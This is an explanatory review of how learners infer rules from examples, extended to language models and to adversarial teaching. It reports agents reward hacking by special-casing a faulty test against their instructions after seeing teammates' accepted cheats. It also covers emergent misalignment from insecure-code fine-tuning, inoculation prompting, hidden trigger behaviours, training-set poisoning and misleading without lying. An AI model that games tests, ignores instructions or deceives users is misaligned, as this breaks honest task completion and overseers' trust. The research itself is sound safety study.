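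The Bayesian law has the advantage that its terms can be interpreted. For example, Arora and colleagues found that training Llama 3.1 8B to be an assistant lowered the prior for harmful behaviour but did not make the behaviour harder to pick up from examples.

### Where a teacher would make a difference

Unlike the pedagogic learner's equation, none of the three Bayesian theories includes a person who could have picked a different example. In all three, the likelihood is the probability of the examples given the concept. Xie and colleagues assume that the shared concept generates each example independently, as in strong sampling. Arora and colleagues also treat a prompt as a series of independent draws. Bigelow and colleagues lower a concept's likelihood only when a label contradicts it, which amounts to weak sampling.

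This difference matters less if the training text contains many lessons. A model could learn from textbooks and tutorials which examples usually accompany which rules. It could then behave like a pedagogic learner by inferring a hidden concept in the ordinary way.

A pedagogic learner should need fewer examples than a literal one. In the earlier example, rule A covers only item a, and rule B covers both a and b. A literal learner who assumes strong sampling doubles the odds on A each time it sees a, and needs seven examples to become 99% sure. A pedagogic learner who expects a teacher of B to show a only a quarter of the time multiplies the odds by four with each example, and needs only four. But task recognition can be just as quick when the task is familiar, so a fair test needs an unfamiliar rule and well-chosen examples.

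A pedagogic learner should also conclude less from an omission when something other than the teacher's choice explains it, such as a length limit that cut off the list of examples, just as the children did when their lesson was interrupted. A learner who assumes the examples were drawn at random would reach the same conclusion with or without such an explanation.

The explanations should differ most clearly when researchers change what they tell the model about who chose the examples. This statement could act merely as extra text that makes one rule more plausible from the start. In the belief-dynamics formula, it would then change b and shift the log odds by the same amount however many examples followed. If the statement changes the model's assumption about how the examples were sampled, it should change γ, the strength of each example, and its effect should grow with the number of examples.

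With the numbers 2, 16 and 4, for example, each number adds about 2 to the log odds of "powers of two" over "even numbers" under strong sampling, and nothing under weak sampling. A gap that widens from 2 to 6 over the three examples would be good evidence that the model takes account of how the examples were chosen, while a constant gap would suggest that the statement had only changed the prior. None of the studies above measured this.

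| Explanation | What makes learning fast | Effect of a missing example | Effect of stating who chose the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden concept, with random draws | Examples that one concept makes much more likely | Some, which an interruption does not change | A constant shift at most |
| Task recognition | A familiar format and familiar labels | Little or none | A shift if the wording suggests a known task |
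| Pattern copying | A close match earlier in the prompt | None | None |
| Pedagogic learner | Examples that rule out rival rules | Large, unless the teacher had to stop | Changes how much each example counts |

### Copying a cheat that nobody was teaching

A recent experiment on AI agents offers a partial test, because it shows what models do with examples that nobody presented as a lesson. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Vaid instructed them not to write code that special-cased the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. *Reward hacking* here meant special-casing the test to pass it, against these instructions. Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

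Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Among those who saw a cheat marked as accepted by the system, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The teammates whose code they saw were trying to pass a test, not to teach other agents.

Explanations that don't involve a teacher can easily account for this, because the cheat gave agents a method that worked when every honest solution failed. Word-for-word copying is not enough to explain it, however, because every agent that cheated in Vaid's first experiment had picked up the approach and written its own code.

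The agents also responded to how the system had judged the cheat. When Vaid showed them the same code and varied only its status, the odds of cheating were 22 times higher if the cheat was marked as accepted than if it was rejected, unlabelled, or accepted and later reversed. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. Matching patterns in the code alone would not produce these differences. Vaid suggests that acceptance acted as permission.

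But rejection offered only limited protection. In a further experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the agents who then saw them (34%) still cheated. A learner who treats examples as advice should not follow one that a reviewer has rejected, but an agent looking for a way to pass the test can still learn how from a rejected example.

Two of Vaid's changes came closer to telling agents why they were seeing an example. In one, the teammate who had cheated endorsed the approach in the team chat, which made the example nearly a recommendation. This made no difference, as 53 of 84 agents cheated with the endorsement and 54 of 84 without it. In the other, a header explained that the record only described what teammates had done and was for information. GPT-4.1's cheating rate went from 86% to 80%, which could easily be chance with 84 agents per condition. A pedagogic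 learner should have responded to both changes, but these results do not rule out that the agents understood the statements and cheated for other reasons.

The experiment is an imperfect test of rule learning because the agents already had the rule in their instructions. It measures when a teammate's behaviour outweighs an instruction. Whether the system accepts that behaviour may matter there, but it would not matter in the same way for working out what "2, 16, 4" illustrates. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw the same kind of accepted cheat.

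## Does the stated purpose of training examples change what a model learns?

A model can also learn from examples through *fine-tuning*, further training that adjusts its weights, which affects later conversations. The request in each example can give a reason for the response, so researchers can change the reason, keep the responses the same, and see whether the model learns something different.

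### Insecure code for a security class

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model learned to write insecure code and also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user complained about her husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

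The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect at lower rates, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when asked for code. The Decoder reports that models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment.

Betley and colleagues then kept the insecure code but rewrote the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original hypothesis for this result, which is that an assistant that writes insecure code for a teacher need not have bad intentions, but one that gives it to a user without saying it is insecure probably does.

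Dubiński and colleagues repeated this control with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. On ordinary questions, the model trained on the educational version gave almost no misaligned answers. But when they wrapped the same questions in a note about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. For example, it answered a question about gender roles by saying that women belong in the kitchen. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wrapping, so the note alone did not cause the misaligned answers. GPT-4o trained on the educational version reached only 0.3%.

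### Asking for the behaviour you don't want

Two papers in October 2025 turned this kind of framing into a training method called *inoculation prompting*. A developer who knows that the training responses contain an unwanted behaviour adds a request for that behaviour to the training prompts and leaves the responses unchanged. After fine-tuning, the developer removes the request, and the model shows less of the behaviour than if it had been trained without the request.

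In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both habits. But when every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English, still often in capitals. In another dataset, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Trained without the instruction, the model later used Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish half included the instruction, it reliably answered in French.

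They then tried the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: the insecure code, examples of reward hacking, and expressions of odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three cases, the sentence greatly reduced misalignment on ordinary questions. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and showed it even when prompted without the sentence.

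Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on smaller open models in four settings:

- **Reward hacking.** Every training solution passed the one visible test by returning the expected value. The inoculation prompts asked for exactly that. With two of the four prompts, Qwen-2-7B ended up solving more problems correctly than before fine-tuning, although it had trained only on hacks.
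- **A misleading pattern in reviews.** Restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores in training. Telling Llama 3 8B about this pattern recovered most of the accuracy that it otherwise lost when the pattern was reversed.
- **Agreeing with the user.** Gemma 2B learned from conversations in which the user's maths was always right. Most prompts that told it to treat the user as correct made it less likely to endorse wrong answers later.
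- **Rude replies.** Four of five prompts asking for mean or harassing replies led to less harassment than ordinary training followed by a request to be nice.

The wording could matter a great deal. In the maths setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Prompts that asked for praise reduced praise but did not stop the model from agreeing with wrong answers. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake on a version of the task rebuilt to prevent shortcuts, so a model that stops agreeing with a false claim may still not give the right answer.

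Results from a commercial system were more encouraging. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own successful attempts. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude.

### When the behaviour comes back

Inoculated models can still produce the unwanted behaviour, sometimes in response to harmless prompts. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring out misalignment in models inoculated against the effects of insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 with the "malicious, evil" sentence and found that other instructions, including one to be "maximally truth-seeking", also produced misaligned answers. The same instructions did not produce them in the original model or in one trained on secure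 code.

One experiment mixed 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when given that instruction. After training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler when they had no system prompt, but they did so nearly every time when the inoculation prompt was restored.

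The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought back the Hitler persona at substantial rates, although it tells the model not to do this. Results varied widely between training runs. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so in 90% of answers. A different inoculation prompt, which described answering like a well-known 20th-century person, left a much narrower trigger. These experiments show that inoculation can create a broad trigger, but not how often it will.

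The triggers are partly predictable. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings the behaviour back more strongly if it puts the model in an internal state close to the one produced by the inoculation prompt. Comparing these internal states predicted the strength of a trigger better than comparing the texts of the prompts did.

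Researchers have tried to narrow the triggers by changing the training data. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues used more varied inoculation prompts on only part of the data. This reduced the unwanted trait under prompts that did not ask for it in all 36 comparisons with the standard method, and the difference was statistically clear in 33. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) restores the inoculation prompt after training and teaches the model to give its normal, harmless responses anyway.

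### Inferred intent or less surprise

These framing effects may arise because the model infers why the assistant gave a response, and so what kind of assistant it is. Suppose a careful assistant would answer a plain request with insecure code 5% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. Insecure code then favours "malicious" by 10 to 1. If the user asks for insecure code for a class, both assistants might supply it 95% of the time, so the code is no longer evidence for either. Tan and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for emergent misalignment, in which the inoculation prompt "explains away" the apparent bad intent.

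The other explanation needs no inference about intent. Training raises the probability of each response, and it changes the model more when the response was improbable. For a one-word response with probability p, each training step pushes up that word's score in proportion to 1 − p. If an instruction raises p from 5% to 95%, the push falls from 0.95 to 0.05, so it is 19 times weaker. The model therefore learns less from the example, and less carries over into conversations without the instruction.

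Wichers and colleagues sketch a version of this idea that refers only to behaviour:

change in the trait without the instruction = k × (final level − starting level)

Both levels on the right are measured with the instruction present, and k is the share of the change that remains when the instruction is removed. Suppose training always ends with the model reward hacking 90% of the time under the training prompt. If the model starts at 10% and trains without an instruction, k is 1 and hacking rises by 80 percentage points. If an instruction already raises hacking to 70% before training, and half of the change carries over, hacking without the instruction rises by only 10 points.

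Both explanations depend on how probable the prompt makes the response. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses the phrase "explaining away" for a calculation that doesn't involve the assistant's motives. The calculation measures how much the instruction increases the log probability of a response (about 2.9 for a rise from 5% to 95%) and subtracts a multiple of this from the training signal. The explanations differ on whether the model also draws a conclusion about the assistant's character, and whether that conclusion affects its behaviour elsewhere.

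### Which results separate them

The evidence fits reduced surprise better, although that explanation is incomplete. Inoculation works for writing in Spanish and in capital letters, where there is no bad motive to excuse. Prompts that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training also tended to inoculate better, with correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in four of the comparisons by Wichers and colleagues. Unrelated prompts, such as one about avoiding the programming language C#, inoculated much less well.

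Tan and colleagues tested this more directly by changing what a model expected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals. "You are Bob" now inoculated against Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction, even though the phrase itself gives no reason to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals, so an expectation learned this way is not always enough.

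Dubiński and colleagues also varied how surprising the training responses were. They trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they tested the model with the same prompt, 21.6% of its answers to other questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself under that prompt. With DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, misalignment under such prompts increased as the training responses became less probable. However, training on self-written answers reduced misalignment only in DeepSeek-V3.1, not in Qwen3-32B.

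Reduced surprise cannot fully explain why inoculation works. None of the inoculation prompts that Wichers and colleagues tried made Qwen-2-7B hack before training, yet they still reduced hacking afterwards. The prompts may have made hacks more probable, but not enough for any to appear, or the model may have learned during training to connect the instruction with the hacks. The Hitler experiment points to the second possibility, because the model had learned the behaviour strongly and tied it to the prompt. When the prompt returned, the model went from claiming to be Hitler 31% of the time to nearly always doing so, which should not have happened if inoculation only made training weaker.

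The same experiments do not fit the intent explanation well. If GPT-4.1 had concluded from the educational data that a harmless assistant was helping a teacher, a later question from a teacher should not have produced sexist answers. And if it had understood why the Hitler answers were there, an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters should not have brought them back. A model could infer intent imperfectly and also learn crude associations with the wording, but then the inference is not needed to explain the trigger.

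In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) calculated how training on the insecure code and on its educational version would change the weights of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The code was identical, but the calculated changes often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions. Giordani takes this as a sign that the model absorbs the intent behind a request. But the difference could also arise because the educational request makes the same code less surprising, which should change what the model learns from it. Giordani also subtracted an average from the changes before comparing them. If that average covered both datasets, subtracting it would tend to make the two groups look opposed.

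The intent explanation has some support. The harmless tastes are the hardest to explain by reduced surprise, because it is unclear why "malicious, evil" would make a liking for recorder solos much more probable. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceives ill intent in such answers anyway. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that adding examples of a model's self-reports to inoculated training reduced the spread of misalignment to related prompts, which would make sense if the model is partly learning a view of itself. As evidence against the intent explanation, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that a question produces more misalignment the closer it is to the training data in the original model's internal representation, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misalignment. It argues that this is different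 from acquiring an evil persona.

A cleaner test would train one model on each of two requests that make insecure code equally probable but differ in what complying implies about the assistant. One user might want the code for a security class, and another might want to plant it in a competitor's website. If only surprise matters, the two models should be equally misaligned on ordinary questions. If models infer character, the second should be more misaligned, because the assistant in its training examples knowingly helps with sabotage. None of the experiments above made this comparison.

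Even that test would concern the assistant's reasons for responding, not the developer's reasons for choosing the examples. Tan and colleagues came closest to stating the developer's purpose in an experiment where GPT-4.1 learned to misbehave only when a request contained a secret trigger. Telling the model during training "You are being finetuned to have an unusual behaviour" gave little protection. Describing the behaviour more accurately, by telling the model that it had an unusual behaviour only when the request contained an unusual token, worked much better.

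## What happens when nobody was teaching

A pedagogic learner gets extra information from what a teacher could have shown but didn't. If the person was only doing a task, these omissions mean much less, and the learner ends up too confident. In the earlier example, rule A covers only item a, and rule B covers both a and b. If someone picks a at random from the items that fit the rule, belief in B should be 1/3. A pedagogic learner who anticipates a teacher for one round at α = 1 puts it at 1/5.

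Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give a more familiar version. A robot knows that it may use the pavement but not whether it may also cross the grass. It watches a person reach a goal by the pavement. If crossing the grass is allowed, a person who only wants to reach the goal is equally likely to take either route, so the robot should lower its probability that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. But someone teaching that grass is allowed would always walk on it. A robot that assumes the person is teaching therefore rules out that grass is allowed, even though the person may just have been going to work and not teaching at all.

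The robot can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real lesson as ordinary behaviour. Its confidence then stays at 1/3 when it could have been certain.

### A game with one shared payoff

To compare the two mistakes, Milli and Dragan use a framework from robotics. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses a person's actions to infer their reward function, a score for how much they want each outcome. It usually assumes that the person acts as if no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that this assumption rules out most teaching. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to show a robot how to make coffee, because the robot never learns where the spare supplies are.

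In an alternative setup, a human and a robot play a game in which both receive the human's reward. Only the human knows the reward function, and the robot starts by assigning a probability to each possible one. The rules don't require the human to teach, but teaching often increases the reward they both receive.

In one example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02, and one of each is worth 1. But if the human makes two staples, a robot that assumes the human simply made the most valuable items will make 90 more staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the human 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

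Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 random reward functions. Demonstrations chosen to inform the robot did better than expert demonstrations on every measure, even though the robot still assumed it was watching an expert. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved larger games of this kind. In their solutions, the human teaches, the robot interprets the behaviour as teaching, and the human ends up better off. But these solutions assume that the human and robot have matching strategies, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in practice.

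### The theorem

Milli and Dragan define two kinds of human and two kinds of robot:

- The literal human, H₀, simply pursues the goal.
- The literal robot, R₀, infers the goal on the assumption that the human is literal.
- The pedagogic human, H₁, acts to inform the literal robot.
- The pedagogic robot, R₁, infers the goal on the assumption that the human is pedagogic.

U(H, R) is the payoff that human H and robot R share, such as the reward they collect or the accuracy of the robot's inference. Each robot plays a *best response* to the human it assumes, meaning no other robot strategy would give a higher payoff with that human. H₁ only needs to be an *improving response*, meaning it does at least as well as H₀ with the literal robot, so the human can teach imperfectly.

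The theorem is that in any game with a shared payoff:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so with a pedagogic human it does at least as well as R₀.
2. H₁ is an improving response to R₀, so with a literal robot it does at least as well as H₀.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so with a literal human it does at least as well as R₁.

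A literal robot with a pedagogic human therefore never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal human. The two-rule example shows the same ranking. Suppose the robot pays a penalty equal to the square of the probability it gives to the wrong rule, and the two rules are equally common:

| Human | Robot | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0.100 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.111 |
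| Literal | Literal | 0.167 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.180 |

Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is more robust, which is true in the worst case, since both robots do worst with a literal human and the literal robot does better with that human. But much of the gap between the two mismatched pairs arises because a pedagogic human gives better examples. A robot can choose how to interpret its human but not which human it gets, and the theorem implies that the pedagogic robot is at least as good when that human is teaching.

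In the table, a learner that expects a lesson does 0.011 better when there is one and 0.013 worse when there isn't, so expecting a lesson is the better choice only if people are teaching more than about 55% of the time.

In some games, the pedagogic robot does no worse than the literal robot when nobody is teaching. In the earlier case of two rules that both cover only x and y, a pedagogic robot that knows which item teachers use for which rule is always right with a teacher and right half the time with someone who picks at random. A literal robot is right half the time with either. The theorem's ranking holds here, but the pedagogic robot is plainly the better choice.

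A robot can also allow for both teaching and ordinary behaviour. If it thinks them equally likely, its belief in B after seeing a should be 3/11, or about 27%, which is between the 1/3 from a literal reading and the 1/5 from assuming that the person is teaching.

### Showing and doing

Milli and Dragan tested the theorem on data from *Showing versus Doing*, in which 60 people recruited online crossed a grid of tiles to reach a goal worth ten points. Each of three tile colours (orange, purple and cyan) could be safe or deduct two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. The participants knew which colours were safe and earned two cents per point.

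One group just had to cross the grid. The experimenters told the other group that someone would watch their route and then cross a different grid, and that their bonus would depend partly on that person's points. The second group's routes would look odd to anyone who thought they were only trying to get across. They made an average of 1.38 return visits to places they had already been, compared with 0.10 in the first group, and they spread their visits more evenly across the colours. Once they had stepped on a coloured tile, 87% of their visits were to coloured tiles, compared with 82% in the first group, although plain white tiles were always safe.

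These detours helped a literal learner, a standard inverse reinforcement learning program with no model of teaching. It recovered the rewards more accurately from the teaching routes than from the ordinary ones.

Milli and Dragan then gave the routes to a literal robot and a pedagogic robot, each of which had to pick the correct reward function out of eight. The pedagogic robot used a model of teaching from cognitive science, with settings that earlier researchers had chosen to match human routes. From most to least accurate, the pairs were:

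1. literal robot, people trying to teach
2. pedagogic robot, people trying to teach
3. literal robot, people just crossing the grid
4. pedagogic robot, people just crossing the grid

As the theorem predicts, treating ordinary behaviour as a lesson was significantly worse than treating a lesson as ordinary behaviour. Surprisingly, the pedagogic robot had no detectable advantage with teachers, the situation it was built for. The literal robot did slightly better with them, but the difference between these top two pairs was small enough to be chance, so the data do not show that the literal robot is better with teachers.

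### Why the pedagogic robot misread real teachers

When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot did perform better. The problem was therefore that real people didn't match the model.

Milli and Dragan's main hypothesis is that people vary in how much they teach. The literal model fit better than the pedagogic model for 89.7% of the people who were just crossing the grid, but the pedagogic model fit better for only 70.0% of those trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% of people taught and the rest just acted, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

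They also tried a model in which each person mixes the two styles from one move to the next. The best single mixture for the whole group was half and half. The pedagogic robot was 97% accurate on simulated people who all behaved that way. When each simulated person had their own mixture, its accuracy again fell to 90%.

This explains only part of the result, because the pedagogic robot was still ahead of the literal robot at 90% in the simulations. Real people must have departed from the model in other ways too. Milli and Dragan consider these unknown departures the best reason to prefer the literal robot. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) recommends the literal assumption for a similar reason, which is that any model of teaching will differ from what people actually do.

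Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people did not make it better at inferring the rewards. The model was the half-and-half mixture, which predicted the teachers' routes far better than either pure model.

Milli and Dragan use an example to show how this can happen. Nine people each have one of two goals. Of the three with goal 1, two go left and one takes the middle path. Of the six with goal 2, two take the middle path and four go right. An accurate model matches these proportions, while an inaccurate model reverses them for goal 2, so that two thirds take the middle path and one third go right. The nine observed choices are four times as probable under the accurate model as under the inaccurate one.

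Going left or right reveals the goal under both models, so only the three people on the middle path test the robot's inference. With equal priors, the accurate model gives each person an even chance of either goal, so the robot's probability of getting all three right is 1/8, or 12.5%. The inaccurate model gives goal 2 a probability of 2/3. Two of the three people have goal 2, so the probability of getting all three right rises to 4/27, or 14.8%.

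The inaccurate model does better because its error offsets the robot's false assumption that the goals are equally common. Goal 2 is twice as common as goal 1. With the correct prior, the accurate model scores 14.8% and the inaccurate one 12.8%. The example proves that better prediction doesn't guarantee better inference, but it doesn't identify what went wrong in the grid.

Another possible cause is that much of a person's route has nothing to do with which colours are safe. A model could predict how often people double back and still misinterpret a colour they skipped. If a teacher would normally visit every safe colour, a pedagogic robot should treat a skipped colour as probably dangerous. A person who forgot about purple, or thought visiting two colours was enough, would then mislead it. Milli and Dragan did not test this explanation.

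They suggest working on the human side instead, by building robots that are easier to teach. A simple, literal robot might be a better partner than a sophisticated one if people can predict what it will conclude.

### When the teacher and the learner both adapt

Artificial agents avoid some of these difficulties because a designer can train both the teacher and the learner. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani trained simulated robot arms to arrange three coloured blocks into 35 configurations. If the red and green blocks are already together, moving the green block to the blue one shows "blue next to green" less ambiguously than moving the blue block over to the other two.

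The pedagogical teacher earned an extra reward in training whenever it could identify its own goal from its own movements. In a test on ambiguous situations, 9% of its demonstrations were ambiguous, compared with 64% for a naive teacher. The "pragmatic" learner earned the same kind of reward while it practised, and the literal learner did not. The table shows how often each learner identified the teacher's goal, and how often it could reach a goal when tested:

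| Teacher | Learner | Goal identified, 100 demonstrations per goal | Goal reached, 100 demonstrations per goal | Goal identified, 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Literal | 31% | 50% | 75% |
| Naive | Pragmatic | 61% | 85% | 76% |
| Pedagogical | Literal | 50% | 63% | 80% |
| Pedagogical | Pragmatic | 69% | 89% | 85% |

The pair in which both sides adapted did best, and its advantage was largest when demonstrations were scarce. The pragmatic learner also did better with a naive teacher. This does not contradict the theorem, because the learner is not a pedagogic robot in Milli and Dragan's sense; Caselles-Dupré and colleagues note that it has no model of the teacher. It learns to act differently for different goals, which makes goals easier to recognise in anyone's movements. The result supports training both sides to reduce ambiguity, but it is not evidence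 that a learner can safely assume it is being taught.

Expecting help can also improve learning from real teachers, as it did in some settings for Ouyang and Frank's pedagogic learner. But the literal learner it was compared with assumed weak sampling, which made it easier to outperform than one that assumes strong sampling.

### How far the theorem reaches

A literal learner can also infer too much from an example. If item a came from weak sampling, belief in B should stay at 1/2, but a literal learner who assumes strong sampling would lower it to 1/3. The theorem's literal robot is safe with a literal human because it models that human's behaviour correctly, and a learner that assumes the wrong kind of random choice loses this protection.

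This matters for language models because people often fill a prompt with whatever examples they have. Someone who pastes in three old emails to show a model their writing style may not have noticed that all three are apologies. None of the experiments in this section tested whether a language model would treat a coincidence like this as intended.

The theorem also requires a shared payoff. A careless or distracted person still benefits when the learner gets the rule right, but a hostile teacher can improve their own payoff by reducing the learner's. The step from H₀ to H₁ then fails, and the proof no longer shows which of the two mistakes is worse.

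## Examples chosen to mislead

Hostile and helpful teachers both predict what the learner will conclude from each available set of examples, then show the set that brings the learner closest to a target rule. They differ in whether that target is false or true. The teacher's equation doesn't require the target to be true, so it also describes someone choosing *adversarial demonstrations*, which are examples meant to make the learner adopt a rule it should not.

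Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, made this connection for programs that learn from data. Machine teaching is the study of which training set will best lead a particular learner to a particular result. Mei and Zhu point out that "teacher" maps directly onto "attacker". Their attacker changes the original data D₀ into new data D, and tries to make this total as small as possible:

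(distance between the model learned from D and the attacker's target) + (effort of changing D₀ into D)

The effort term is there because small changes are harder to notice. One of their examples uses the number of days that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the data slopes downwards, which indicates warming, and the attacker wants to hide the trend. If effort means the total size of the changes, the attack that takes the least effort alters the figure for a single year.

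This attacker knows exactly how the learner works and can falsify the data, which are both big advantages. The learner is also literal, meaning it learns as if nobody had interfered with the data. An adversary who can only show true examples has fewer options but can still do a lot of damage.

### Misleading without lying

Suppose a man comes home from Las Vegas having won $2,000 at poker and lost $4,500 on other games, and his wife asks if he gambled. "I won $2,000 playing poker" is true, but a trusting listener will assume he would have mentioned any losses. Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017), in *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, gave 96 students seven scenarios like this one. The students chose the whole truth in 37% of their answers, a misleading truth in 37%, something uninformative in 15% and an outright lie in 10%.

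Ransom and colleagues then had people play a pirate who must give an explorer a hint about buried treasure. Both players saw four maps, one of them genuine, and the pirate could only reveal places where there was treasure. The pirate could mislead the explorer by choosing true locations that looked like the outline of a wrong map, or give an uninformative hint that fit all four maps equally well.

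The uninformative hint was the most popular overall. People chose the misleading hint less often when it also ruled out one or two of the false maps, since it then gave away information. In the second experiment, the 76 participants chose the misleading hint far more often when the explorer thought it came from a teammate than when the explorer suspected an opponent. An earlier attempt to vary suspicion, by changing how many of the pirate's crew were deceivers, had no detectable effect. Nobody played the explorer, so these experiments show when people expect a misleading hint to work, not how often it does.

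To model the game, Ransom and colleagues let α, the exponent in the teacher's equation, be negative, so that the sender favours examples that lower the receiver's belief in the truth. In the two-rule example (A covers only item a, and B covers both a and b), a helpful teacher of B with α = 1 shows item a one quarter of the time, while a sender with α = −1 shows it three quarters of the time. The receiver infers the truth and the sender's goal together, as in the model in Shafto, Eaves and colleagues' *Epistemic trust*.

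*To catch a liar* (Montague, Navarro and colleagues, 2011) studied real learners. Pairs of students played a game in which an informant gave hints about a hidden rectangle to a learner, who could also check points independently. The researchers told half of the informants to help and half to hinder, and warned learners that they might have either kind. Hindering informants were allowed to lie, and about 41% of their hints were lies, compared with 7% for helpers. The hindering informants also gave many true but nearly useless hints, such as points far outside the rectangle.

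Learners with a hindering informant drew less accurate rectangles. They noticed that something was wrong, rating these informants 9.5 on average on a scale from 1 (extremely deceptive) to 21 (extremely helpful), compared with 16.6 for helpers. But they checked only 29% of the hints, almost the same as the 28% that learners with helpers checked. Checking a hint used up one of their five chances to gather evidence about each rectangle, which may explain why they checked so few.

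Knowing that someone has bad motives is also harder to use than knowing that they lie. Montague and colleagues describe an experiment by Mascaro and Sperber in which a puppet told children which of two boxes held a sweet. If the experimenter said that the puppet always lies, four-year-olds usually chose the other box. If the experimenter said only that the puppet didn't want them to find the sweet, children didn't do about as well until they were six.

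### How much trust is safe?

Suppose rule B is true, and an adversary who can't lie wants the learner to believe A. The adversary shows example a, because example b would reveal B at once. The learner doesn't know who chose the example, and gives probability t to a helpful teacher and 1 − t to the adversary.

If A is true, both of them must show a, since nothing else fits. If B is true, the helpful teacher shows a 1/4 of the time and the adversary always does, so the probability of seeing a is t/4 + (1 − t), or 1 − 3t/4. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives:

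belief in A after seeing a = 1 ÷ (2 − 3t/4)

The table shows this belief for several levels of trust, and again after the same source has shown *a* four times. Since B is true, lower numbers are better.

| Learner | Belief in A after one a | Belief in A after four |
|---|---|---|
| Certain the source is helpful (t = 1) | 0.80 | 0.996 |
| t = 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| t = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Certain the source is hostile (t = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
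| Literal learner | 0.67 | 0.94 |

After one example, reasoning about intent protects the learner only if t, the learner's confidence that the source is acting in good faith, is below 2/3. Above that, the learner ends up more wrong than a literal learner, who doesn't consider the source. Even a learner with some doubt, who is 90% sure of the source's good faith, is easier to mislead than the literal one.

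A little suspicion protects a learner much more against a long run of misleading examples than against a single one. The literal learner's belief in A approaches certainty with each new a. The learner with t = 0.9 allows for an adversary who would keep showing a forever, so its belief never rises above 0.91. After four examples, reasoning about intent gives more protection than the literal reading for any t below about 0.94.

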